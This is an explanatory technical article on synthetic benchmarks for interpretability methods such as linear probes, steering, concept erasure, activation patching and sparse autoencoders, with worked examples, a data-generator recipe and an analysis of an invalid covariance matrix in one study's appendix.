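# Synthetic benchmarks for testing probing and representation-editing methods in neural networks

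## What is being tested, and why artificial data are used

A synthetic benchmark for interpretability methods is a test on data whose internal structure someone chose in advance. The researcher runs a method on the data and compares the result with the known structure. Probing methods read a concept, such as the tense of a sentence, from the numbers inside a neural network. Editing methods change those numbers to remove the concept or alter what the network does. Researchers developed both kinds of method for real networks, mostly language models, where nobody knows the correct answer.

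### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, that is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, this representation has 768 entries for every word or word fragment. A single entry may not mean anything by itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Researchers therefore look for meaning in combinations of entries.

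A *concept direction* is one such combination, a fixed vector along which representations shift when the concept is present or grows stronger. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts have such directions. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), separates a weak version (some concepts have directions) from a strong one (all do) and finds much better support for the weak one. The maker of a synthetic benchmark can construct the data so that the hypothesis is true.

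A *probe* is a simple model, usually a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a concept from representations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a representation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which gives the score *w · h* + *b*. For example, if *h* = (2, 1, −1) and a tense probe has weights *w* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and constant *b* = −1, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) − 1 = 1. A positive score means "past tense", and the usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻¹), gives about 0.73. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until such probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The weights then serve as an estimate of the concept direction. Researchers can also estimate this direction with less computation and no training, by subtracting the average representation of present-tense sentences from the average of past-tense ones.

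### Four kinds of edit

The same small vectors show what the editing methods do.

*Adding a vector*, often called steering, replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* for some direction *v* and strength α. With *v* = *w* and α = −3, the example becomes (0.2, −1.4, −1) and its score drops from 1 to −2, so the probe's prediction changes to "present tense". In a real network, the researcher runs the remaining layers on the changed vector and observes the output.

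*Concept erasure* changes representations so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict the concept from them. The simplest version subtracts the vector's component along the concept direction. Here that component is 2*w*, and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6, −1). Every representation edited this way gets the same score, −1, so this probe can no longer detect the concept, though a newly trained one may still detect it along another direction.

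An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, copies part of one representation into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the version that copies a component's whole output. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the output of one component, and inserts it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can also copy only the part along one direction. If the source representation is (−2, −1, 3), its part along *w* is −2*w*. Replacing the 2*w* in our example with −2*w* gives (−0.4, −2.2, −1), with the third entry unchanged. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

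A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained without labels to approximate each representation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. To edit a representation, a researcher sets one direction's coefficient to zero, or raises it, and puts the rebuilt vector back into the network. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, so inserting it alters the representation even when the researcher changes no coefficient. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), inserting an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4 worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

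### How a good score can mislead

A probe can accurately detect a concept that the network has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into one vector) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition they kept only past-tense sentences, so tense was constant and could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. For one encoder, probe accuracy was 82.8% in this condition and 82.9% after training on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. Accuracy fell to just over 60% when the word vectors were initialized randomly, so much of the information had come from pretrained word vectors. The representation did contain tense, but that does not show that the network relied on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*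 (2026), a review of the field, warns that later layers may never use what a probe can decode.

Worse, a probe can appear to detect a concept that the representation does not encode. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes experiments on artificial sentences in which the representation encoded the main-task feature but not the concept. When the main-task and concept labels were unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. Accuracy rose as the labels became more correlated, because the probe could use the main-task feature to predict the concept label.

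An edit can mislead in a similar way, by changing the output as predicted but through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, forms the representation (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The second entry is always zero, so the output is always *x* and comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry has no effect on the output.

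The network's hidden state is (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when the input is 5. Suppose we take the first state and replace only its component along the diagonal between the first two entries with the corresponding component of the second state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judged by the output alone, the swap is a complete success, but it left the third entry unchanged. It used the difference between the inputs in the first entry, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second entry, which is normally zero.

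Adding a vector can do the same. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small circuit that sorts vectors into class A or class B, with two example vectors for each class. Adding the difference between the class averages makes the circuit classify both B vectors as A. But for one of them, the classification now depends entirely on a unit that stays at zero for every natural vector of either class. For the other, it depends on a unit that natural A vectors also activate. An experimenter who looked only at the classifications would count the two edits as equally successful.

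Something similar seems to happen in real models. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go shopping and John then hands something to somebody. The correct last word is the name that has appeared only once, Mary. Swapping the whole activation of one layer between sentences with the names in opposite order strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%. Swapping a single learned direction in the same layer reduced that preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. They conclude that swapping the full direction had activated a dormant pathway.

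In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note that other researchers dispute this reading, and they offer a more general account. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, replacing the entire last state before the output shifted the answer exactly as much as replacing the input did. Replacing only one learned direction of that state shifted it three times as much. Most excess of this kind disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective so that it no longer rewarded ever larger effects.

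### The missing answer key

Researchers can argue indefinitely about what a learned direction does in a real model, because there is no known answer to check against. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, says that the "true features" of language models are unknown, so researchers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by indirect scores. In this literature, a feature is an elementary unit of the network's own representation, which may or may not match a human concept. More experiments on behaviour do not necessarily help. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different algorithms can fit the same network equally well, and that one algorithm can fit several different subspaces (sets of directions) of the same network.

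Even the three-entry network above has this ambiguity. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of its representation makes the diagonal the direction that carries the signal and the other two axes the idle pair. The network's behaviour and weights are compatible with both descriptions. They argue that the choice between descriptions is less arbitrary in a large model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components. In the toy network, though, the third entry is the right answer only because the network's makers treat the entries as the natural units.

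The maker of a synthetic benchmark decides in advance, and states openly, which directions carry which concept and what a correct edit should do. This built-in structure is the benchmark's *ground truth*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, a lower-bound test, because a sparse autoencoder that fails on data built with concepts as directions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is weaker evidence, since the real model may lack the structure that made the artificial case easy.

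### What can be artificial

Synthetic tests differ in how much of the system the researcher makes up.

The most thorough option is to *draw the vectors directly from a distribution*, without using a network to produce them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combine 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions, and Grant and colleagues draw vectors with two meaningful entries and sixteen entries of noise. The random procedure that produces the vectors and their labels is called the *generator*. The researcher knows every direction and every label. But no network uses these vectors, so to test whether an edit changes behaviour, the researcher must first train one on them, as Grant and colleagues did, and how that network works is again unknown.

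Another option is to *pass artificial inputs through an encoder*. Ravichander and colleagues trained an encoder to judge whether two strings of the letters a, b and c began with the same letter, and inserted a c into half of the strings at random. Probes on the trained encoder detected the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and tested SAEs on the vectors that two existing image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, produce from them. With this approach, the experimenter knows what each input contains and how two inputs differ, but does not control whether or where the encoder represents that information.

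Finally, researchers can *build a network around a chosen mechanism* by writing the weights by hand, compiling them from a program, or training the network until a particular part of it carries a particular variable. The three-entry network is a small example. Unlike the other designs, this one provides ground truth about the network's computation, but the network may differ from those that ordinary training produces.

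In this field, "synthetic data" can also mean text written by a language model. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write responses that contain a given concept, and they call the resulting labels ground truth. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for monitoring deployed models on 10 to 590 machine-written conversations. Such text comes with the known labels needed to train a probe or measure its accuracy. But nobody chose how Gemma-3-27B-IT, the main model in Checkervarty's experiments, represents a high-stakes conversation, so the labels cannot show whether a probe found the right direction.

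### Three questions about a method

These benchmarks test whether the concept can be predicted from the representation, whether the method found the right direction, and whether the edit does what was intended and nothing else. A method can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

Suppose a generator writes tense into the first entry of each vector and sentence length into the second, each as +1 or −1, and makes the two entries agree in 90% of examples. Length is a *nuisance* here, meaning an attribute other than the target concept that may be correlated with it. A tense probe that puts all its weight on the second entry is right 90% of the time, but its direction is at 90 degrees to the true tense direction. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction to a vector therefore changes the length entry and leaves the tense entry unchanged.

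Measuring prediction requires only labels, so researchers can do it on real networks too. Checking whether a direction is right requires a known direction to compare it with. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). An SAE's reconstruction error, the distance between a vector and its rebuilt version, does not measure any of the three. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one type of SAE improved its reconstruction without learning the true directions.

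The question about edits is the hardest to answer because it also concerns everything the edit should have left unchanged. Even an edit along the correct direction can change more than intended. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's natural value by up to fifteen, which may well push the vector outside the range the network ever produces. IIA measures only whether the output matches the prediction, not how the network produced it, as the swap from 1 to 5 showed.

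Some scores for real models measure side effects. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the SAE directions that matter most to one concept's probe, then compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for related concepts. But Chanin found that at one common setting this score fell as SAEs received more training, so by this measure an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one. With a generator, the researcher can instead change the concept, hold every other random draw fixed, and compute the vector that a perfect edit would produce.

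## How a synthetic representation is built

Grant and colleagues tested interchange interventions on vectors that stand in for one layer of a network. Their generator is small enough to work through by hand, and many other benchmarks vary the same few components.

### Ten classes on a grid

Each vector begins with two features. The first, g₁, is −1 or 1, and the second, g₂, is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The ten possible pairs are the ten classes. The generator adds a little noise to both features and appends 16 random numbers that have nothing to do with the class:

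```
h = (g₁ + e₁,  g₂ + e₂,  n₁, n₂, ..., n₁₆)

(e₁, e₂) ~ Normal(0, C)        C = | 0.01    c   |
                                   |  c     0.01 |

n₁, ..., n₁₆ ~ Normal(0, 1), all independent
```

Normal(0, 1) is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The diagonal of the covariance matrix *C* holds the variances of e₁ and e₂. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation (typical distance from the mean) of 0.1. The entry *c* is their covariance, which is positive when e₁ and e₂ tend to have the same sign.

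An example from the class (1, 3) might come out as

(1.05, 2.89, 0.31, −1.42, 0.08, 0.95, −0.67, 1.88, −0.23, 0.54, −1.10, 0.12, 0.73, −0.39, −2.05, 0.46, 1.21, −0.81).

Only the first two entries depend on the class. The nearest other classes are (1, 2) and (1, 4), and noise would have to shift the second entry by more than 0.5, or five standard deviations, to bring the vector closer to one of them. This almost never happens, so a good classifier can label practically every vector correctly. The appended numbers are far larger than the noise on the features and account for 84% of the vectors' total variance.

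A perfect edit of this example into class (1, 1) subtracts 2 from the second entry and leaves the other entries unchanged, which gives (1.05, 0.89, 0.31, …).

Grant and colleagues trained a classifier on these vectors. It first rescales every entry to mean 0 and variance 1. A hidden layer then computes 128 weighted sums of the 18 entries and sets the negative ones to zero. After a second rescaling, an output layer turns the results into ten scores, one per class. Training minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Each training step switches off each hidden unit with probability 0.5, a standard way to reduce overfitting. Training runs for at most 300 passes through the data. The classifier has about 4,000 trainable parameters.

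For the interventions, Grant and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns an invertible matrix. Multiplying *h* by this matrix should give a vector in which one chosen entry holds one feature. The researcher swaps that entry between two examples, then multiplies by the inverse to return to the original space.

To test whether a learned matrix works on new classes, Grant and colleagues split the ten classes in two ways. In the default split, each part has eight classes, six of which are in both parts. One classifier learns all ten classes, while the matrix learns from one part and is tested on the other, so two of the eight test classes are new to it. The harder split uses two groups of four classes with none in common, so all four test classes are new to the matrix, and the remaining two classes are dropped. The "sparse" group has wider spacing than the "dense" group,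 and each group has its own classifier. Grant and colleagues show the groups' membership in a plot. One choice that would fit their description is g₂ = 2 or 3 for the dense group and g₂ = 0 or 4 for the sparse one, each with both values of g₁.

### A covariance matrix that no data can have

The appendix gives the covariance *c* as 0.2, but two random numbers with variances of 0.01 cannot have that covariance. The variance of their difference, e₁ − e₂, would be 0.01 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.38, and a variance cannot be negative because it is an average of squares. Their correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, would be 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 20, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

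The usual check is to compute the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along the main axes of the cloud of points. For a two-by-two matrix with equal variances *v* and covariance *c*, the eigenvalues are *v* + *c* and *v* − *c*. Here they are 0.21 and −0.19, so this is not a valid covariance matrix, because a variance cannot be negative.

The 0.2 is most likely meant as a correlation. The covariance is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 0.012 and 0.008. Each class forms a slightly elongated cloud, with a standard deviation of 0.110 along one diagonal and 0.089 along the other. Treating 0.2 as a standard deviation and squaring it, as the appendix does with 0.1, would still not give a valid covariance matrix, because the covariance of 0.04 would exceed the variance of 0.01.

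It is unclear which matrix the experiments used. The code is public in grantsrb's *rep_divergence* repository, where most of the analyses are in notebooks, but the repository's front page gives no formula for the noise. An earlier version of the appendix uses 64 appended dimensions instead of 16 but has the same impossible matrix.

NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, requires a covariance matrix without negative eigenvalues. By default, it only warns the user when a matrix has one, and the resulting behaviour is undefined according to its documentation. Its default method, singular value decomposition, uses only non-negative values, so the eigenvalue −0.19 becomes 0.19. By calculation, the noise would then have variance 0.20 and covariance 0.01, instead of the specified variance of 0.01 and covariance of 0.20.

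The reported results make this accident unlikely. With a variance of 0.20, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.45, almost half the distance between neighbouring classes, and even the best possible classifier would label only about 78% of the vectors correctly. Grant and colleagues report an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.997, which would be impossible with such data. The variance was therefore probably close to 0.01, although the reported accuracy does not determine the covariance.

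In a thread on NumPy's discussion list, *warning or error for non-physical multivariate_normal covariance matrices?*, a user who made the same mistake describes getting "very strange results" before noticing that the covariance matrix was impossible. The user checked for a negative determinant. That works for the matrix above, whose determinant is 0.01² − 0.2² = −0.0399, but it can miss a larger matrix with two negative eigenvalues, because their product is positive. Computing the smallest eigenvalue is safer. NumPy also has an option to raise an error instead of a warning.

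### Three places where correlation can enter

With *c* = 0.002, the first two entries have a correlation of only about 0.001 across Grant and colleagues' whole data set. Every value of g₁ occurs equally often with every value of g₂, so the features are correlated only within each class. In other generators, the correlation is elsewhere, which changes what a method has to overcome.

The entries of a vector can be correlated because the labels are. In the earlier example, the tense and length labels, *a* and *b*, agree 90% of the time, so their correlation is 0.8. Suppose the vector is (*a*, *b*) plus independent noise in each entry. On a plot, the points form round clouds at the four corners of a square, two crowded and two sparse. Within each cloud, the two entries are independent.

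*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) states this design in general form. Each vector is drawn from a cloud centred at [*y*μ_c ; *a*μ_s], where *y* is the label and *a* is an attribute, with equal noise variance in every direction. How often *y* and *a* agree can be set separately from how far each shifts the vector (the lengths of μ_c and μ_s). *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses 90% agreement and sets the noise variance to 100 on the entries that depend on the label and 1 on those that depend on the attribute, which encourages a model to rely on the attribute.

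Leaving out classes can create this kind of correlation by accident. If a split of the ten-class grid drops (−1, 4) and (1, 0), g₂ tends to be higher when g₁ = 1, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.41. Dropping two classes with the same g₂ leaves the correlation at 0.

The correlation can be placed between the features that cause the labels. For example, two continuous features z₁ and z₂ can have a correlation of 0.8, with each label set to the sign of its feature. A plot of the examples then shows a tilted ellipse, which the axes divide into quadrants. The labels agree in about 80% of examples, and 90% agreement would require a feature correlation of 0.95. Even within the quadrant where both labels are positive, a large z₁ tends to come with a large z₂. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tests concept erasure on correlated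 features of this kind.

One feature can also be a noisy copy of another. In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (2020), x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 plus noise, and together they define the groups to be explained. A third variable is pure noise, and a fourth, x₄, is x₁ plus a little more noise. A correct explanation includes x₁ and leaves out x₄, although x₄ tracks the groups almost as well. The paper gives the noise as N(0, 0.2) for x₁ and x₂, and N(0, 0.05) for the noise added to x₁ to make x₄. If the second parameter of each distribution is a variance, x₁ and x₄ have a correlation of 0.95; if it is a standard deviation, the correlation is 0.996.

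The noise within a class can be correlated. For example, a single label *a* can be represented by the vector (*a*, 0) plus noise whose two entries each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The points then form two tilted ellipses side by side. The second entry alone carries no information about the label, but a classifier with weights (1, −0.8) uses it to subtract part of the noise in the first. This classifier is right 95% of the time, against 84% for one that uses only the first entry. Neuroscientists use the term "noise correlation" when two neurons fluctuate together over repetitions of the same stimulus.

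The correlation in Grant and colleagues' generator is within-class. An interchange intervention breaks it because the edited vector takes e₁ from one example and e₂ from another. The resulting mismatch with natural vectors is a small example of *divergence*, the distance between edited representations and those that occur naturally.

### Overlapping directions

In all these examples each concept has an axis to itself. In a more general design, the directions themselves can overlap, meaning that they are not at right angles. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, model a representation as two concepts plus noise, which we can write as

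*h* = *a u* + *b v* + noise,

where *u* and *v* are the directions of the two concepts. The angle between *u* and *v*, the correlation between *a* and *b*, and the covariance of the noise are then separate choices. Right angles do not make concepts independent, as *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* points out, and independent concepts can have overlapping directions. Some overlap is unavoidable when a benchmark has more directions than dimensions, as *SynthSAEBench* does.

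For example, let *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), let *a* and *b* be independent, and leave out the noise. The vector is then (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*). Its two entries have a correlation of 0.51 even though the concepts are uncorrelated, so a correlation between entries does not show that the concepts are correlated.

The table compares this example with the three above. In every row, the first concept lies along (1, 0). The middle column gives the direction from one class average to the other, and the last column gives the weights of a probe fitted by least squares. Both are calculated for very large samples and scaled so that the first entry is 1.

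| Example | Difference of class averages | Least-squares probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated labels (noise variance 0.25) | (1, 0.8), 39° off | (1, 0.33), 18° off |
| Correlated features | (1, 0.8), 39° off | (1, 0), correct |
| Correlated noise within a class | (1, 0), correct | (1, −0.8), 39° off |
| Overlapping directions, independent concepts | (1, 0), correct | (1, −0.75), 37° off |

Correlated labels or features tilt the class averages, because examples with *a* = 1 usually also have *b* = 1. Correlated noise and overlap don't affect the averages, but they tilt the probe, because it uses the second entry to cancel interference in the first.

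A probe trained on only the first label gives the same result for the last two rows, because an independent concept along an overlapping direction affects it in the same way as correlated noise. The rows differ for editing, because when *b* is a concept in its own right, a correct edit of *a* must preserve it. Subtracting the component of *h* along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8*b*), which does not depend on *a*. Subtracting the component along the probe's direction leaves a multiple of 0.6*a* + *b*, which still helps to predict *a*.

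A benchmark therefore needs to state which direction is the correct answer. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the direction along which a representation encodes a concept from the direction used to read it out. In its synthetic test, it scores estimates by their cosine with the true encoding directions. In the example with overlap, the probe reads *a* without error, but its direction has a cosine of only 0.8 with *u*.

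### The remaining choices

When a generator's labels are perfectly separable, as they practically are in Grant and colleagues' data, a probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that it has found the right direction. A probe for g₁ with weights (1, 0.3) on the first two entries is 17 degrees off and still labels more than 99.9% of their vectors correctly. Adding noise to the features makes accuracy more sensitive to direction. The generator can also flip a share η of the labels at random. With two equally common classes, this multiplies the difference between the class averages by 1 − 2η without changing its direction.

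In small samples, flipped labels can still push a classifier towards the wrong feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, use a generator with separate settings for the label-flip rate η, the rate γ at which a nuisance agrees with the true label, and the number of extra noise dimensions. With enough extra dimensions, a linear classifier can memorize every example that its main rule gets wrong. Out of *n* examples, a classifier that relies on the correct feature has to memorize only the η*n* with flipped labels, while one that relies on the nuisance has to memorize (1 − γ)(1 − η)*n* + γη*n*. The difference, *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), appears in Qiao and Low's theorem.

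For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.9, relying on the nuisance means memorizing 100 more examples when no labels are flipped, but only 50 more when a quarter are flipped. Memorizing an example makes the weights larger, and this type of training favours small weights, so label noise reduces the penalty for using the nuisance. In Qiao and Low's simulations, label noise raised the error much more in the minority group, where the nuisance disagrees with the label, than in the majority. They also compared training methods on real benchmark data and found no clear evidence that robustness to label noise improved results.

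The features can lie on coordinate axes, as Grant and colleagues' do, or the researcher can multiply all vectors by one random rotation matrix. Rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it doesn't affect a least-squares probe, but it does affect methods that treat entries separately, such as a search for single meaningful neurons or a penalty that favours probes with few non-zero weights.

Rotation may also matter in Grant and colleagues' own experiment. Their version of DAS builds its matrix as (*MM*ᵀ + 0.1*I*)*S*, where *M* starts as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1/18, *I* is the identity matrix and *S* is diagonal. The initial diagonal entries of the bracketed matrix work out to about 0.16, and the off-diagonal entries to around 0.01 in size. The search therefore starts close to a matrix that keeps the axes separate, which is already a good answer when the features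 lie on axes. A random rotation would remove this advantage. Qiao and Low include a variant of their data with a random projection of the features.

A larger sample reduces errors from chance but not errors built into the method. For instance, the 39-degree error of the class averages under correlated labels would remain with a billion examples. With correlated labels, the number of examples in which the labels disagree often matters more than the total. At 90% agreement, the labels disagree in about 100 of 1,000 examples, but in only about five of 50. Qiao and Low found that more data reduced the error in all groups even with noisy labels. Grant and colleagues do not state how many examples they drew per class.

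Researchers can find out which feature a classifier uses by testing it on data where the nuisance feature is independent of the label. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023), the nuisance matches the label in 900 of 1,000 two-dimensional training points. The noise variance is 0.6 on the correct feature and 0.1 on the nuisance. If both features are centred on −1 and 1, a classifier that uses only the correct feature is right 90.2% of the time on test data with the same correlation, and one that uses only the nuisance is right 89.9% of the time. When the nuisance is independent of the label, the first classifier stays at 90.2% and the second drops to 50%.

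Researchers can also report the classifier's error on its worst group, where a group is a combination of label and nuisance attribute. Groups are easier to compare in synthetic data because they can be made to differ only in label and attribute, as in the generator of *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In real data, one group may also have noisier labels, for example.

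Removing the correlation in the noise from the test set has a different effect, because a probe that exploits this correlation is not confusing the label with something else. In the two-ellipse example, making the noise uncorrelated lowers the accuracy of the probe with weights (1, −0.8) from 95% to 78%, which is worse than the 84% that the probe using only the first entry gets in both cases. A test set meant to predict how a probe will do on a network's real representations should therefore keep the noise correlated.

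### The recipe in pseudocode

This version follows Grant and colleagues, with 0.2 read as a correlation, and adds settings for label correlation, flipped labels and rotation.

```
settings:
  P        probability of each grid point (1/10 each;
           unequal values can correlate the two features)
  s, r     noise: standard deviation 0.1, correlation 0.2
  k        extra noise dimensions: 16
  eta      share of labels to flip: 0
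  R        identity matrix, or one random rotation
           for the whole data set

C = s² × [[1, r], [r, 1]]
if smallest eigenvalue of C < 0: stop

make_data(N, P):
  repeat N times:
    g = grid point drawn from P
    e = two numbers drawn from Normal(0, C)
    n = k numbers drawn from Normal(0, 1)
    h = R × (g + e, n)
    y = class of g
    with probability eta: y = a different class
    store h, y, g, e, n

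train = make_data(N_train, P)
test  = make_data(N_test, equal probabilities)

perfect_edit(example, new_g) = R × (new_g + e, n)
```

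## What extra noise dimensions test

In the grid data, two entries of each vector depend on the class and 16 do not. A language model's representation has hundreds or thousands of entries, so a researcher has to find a concept among much more unrelated variation. The number of extra noise dimensions, *k*, sets how hard this is in the synthetic data. A larger *k* makes the concept direction harder to estimate and the training labels easier to fit.

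### Errors in the estimated direction

The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the difference between two class averages. Suppose the classes differ by *d* along one entry, every entry has noise with standard deviation *s*, and there are *n* examples per class. An average of *n* noisy numbers has variance *s*²/*n*, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2*s*²/*n*. In each noise dimension the true difference is zero and the estimate consists entirely of this error. Over *k* dimensions the squared errors add up to about 2*ks*²/*n*, so the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

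```
d / sqrt(d² + 2ks²/n)
```

The table applies this formula to *d* = *s* = 1. It also gives the calculated accuracy of a classifier that uses the estimated direction, with its threshold midway between the two averages. The classes overlap so much that even the true direction gives 69% accuracy.

| Noise dimensions | Examples per class | Cosine with true direction | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
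|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 0.78 | 74% | 65% |
| 256 | 50 | 0.30 | 95% | 56% |
| 256 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 70% | 68% |

The worst direction, 73 degrees from the true one, has the best training accuracy because it picks up noise that happens to help classify the 100 training examples. Accuracy on new data ranks the three directions correctly, though the differences can be small. From the first row to the last, the angle to the true direction shrinks from 39 degrees to 18, but accuracy rises by only three percentage points.

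The cosine depends on *k* and *n* only through their ratio, so doubling the number of noise dimensions doubles the number of examples needed. When *d* = *s*, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 18 or 19 examples per class for every noise dimension. With 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's representations, that is about 14,000 examples per class. If the gap between the classes is three times as large, about 1,600 are enough.

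Other concepts also add to the error. To estimate the direction of g₁ in the grid data, a researcher compares vectors with g₁ = 1 to vectors with g₁ = −1. Within each group, g₂ has variance 2, so it contributes as much error as two noise dimensions unless the researcher draws the same number of examples for each value of g₂.

### Separating random labels

A linear classifier can go further and fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are coin tosses. Whether it can do so depends on the number of points *N* and the number of dimensions *D*. There are 2^*N* ways to label *N* points with two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these labellings that a plane through the origin can separate. He credits the count to earlier authors, but it is usually known by his name, from a paper he published in 1965:

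```
C(N, D) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + ... + (N−1 choose D−1) ]
```

The formula requires that every *D* of the points are linearly independent, which is practically certain for vectors with random noise in every entry.

With four points in two dimensions, a line through the origin passes each point twice in one full turn. The labelling changes at every pass, so the line produces eight of the 16 possible labellings.

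Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general formula by adding one point at a time. If a plane that separates the existing points under a given labelling can also pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so *C*(*N* + 1, *D*) = *C*(*N*, *D*) + *C*(*N*, *D* − 1).

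When *N* = 2*D*, the bracket in the formula contains half of the binomial coefficients, so a plane can separate exactly half of all labellings. The grid data have 18 dimensions, which puts this halfway point at 36 points. A plane can separate 96% of labellings of 27 points, but fewer than 1% of labellings of 54. A probe with a constant *b* has one more number to adjust, which moves the halfway point to 38.

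The change is more abrupt in high dimensions. With 768 entries, a plane can separate almost every labelling of 1,400 points and almost none of 1,700. Many probing data sets have fewer than 1,400 points. A perfect training score on such a data set is no evidence that the representation encodes the concept, because the probe would probably have scored as well with random labels.

Cover also asked how far a perfect fit to the training data determines the class of a new point. He calls a new point ambiguous if some planes that separate the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. If 36 randomly labelled training points in 18 dimensions happen to be separable, his formula gives a 79% chance that a new point is ambiguous. With 180 training points, the chance is still 11%. His calculation leaves out the tendency of real categories to form clusters, which makes them easier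 to learn than random labels.

Researchers therefore need held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. If the two classes are equally common, a probe that has only fitted coincidences will classify about half of these examples correctly.

### Variance is not importance

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use labels. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Extra noise dimensions affect PCA differently, because their effect depends on how their variance compares with that of the features.

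In the grid data, the five-valued feature g₂ has a variance of 2, while the two-valued g₁ and each extra noise dimension have a variance of 1. PCA therefore finds g₂ easily. With 1,000 vectors, the first component has a calculated cosine of about 0.98 with the g₂ axis. The small noise on the features raises the variance of g₁ only to 1.01, so PCA would need more than 100,000 vectors to distinguish g₁ from the extra noise dimensions. With fewer, PCA spreads g₁ over several components, each of them mostly noise.

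The classifier needs both features to tell the ten classes apart, so PCA finds g₂ first only because of the values Grant and colleagues chose. If they had used −2 and 2 for g₁, its variance would be 4 and PCA would find it first. Researchers commonly rescale every entry to variance 1 before running PCA, in which case PCA finds neither feature.

In real models, too, high variance can be a poor guide to which directions a task requires. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, removed the ten highest-variance directions from several models' representations and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. The accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small open model, went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the level of guessing. The comparison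 is uneven, since the first edit keeps almost all of the directions and the second removes almost all of them. Still, the model could answer these questions without its ten highest-variance directions, and keeping only those directions discarded information it needed.

### Sweeps over the number of noise dimensions

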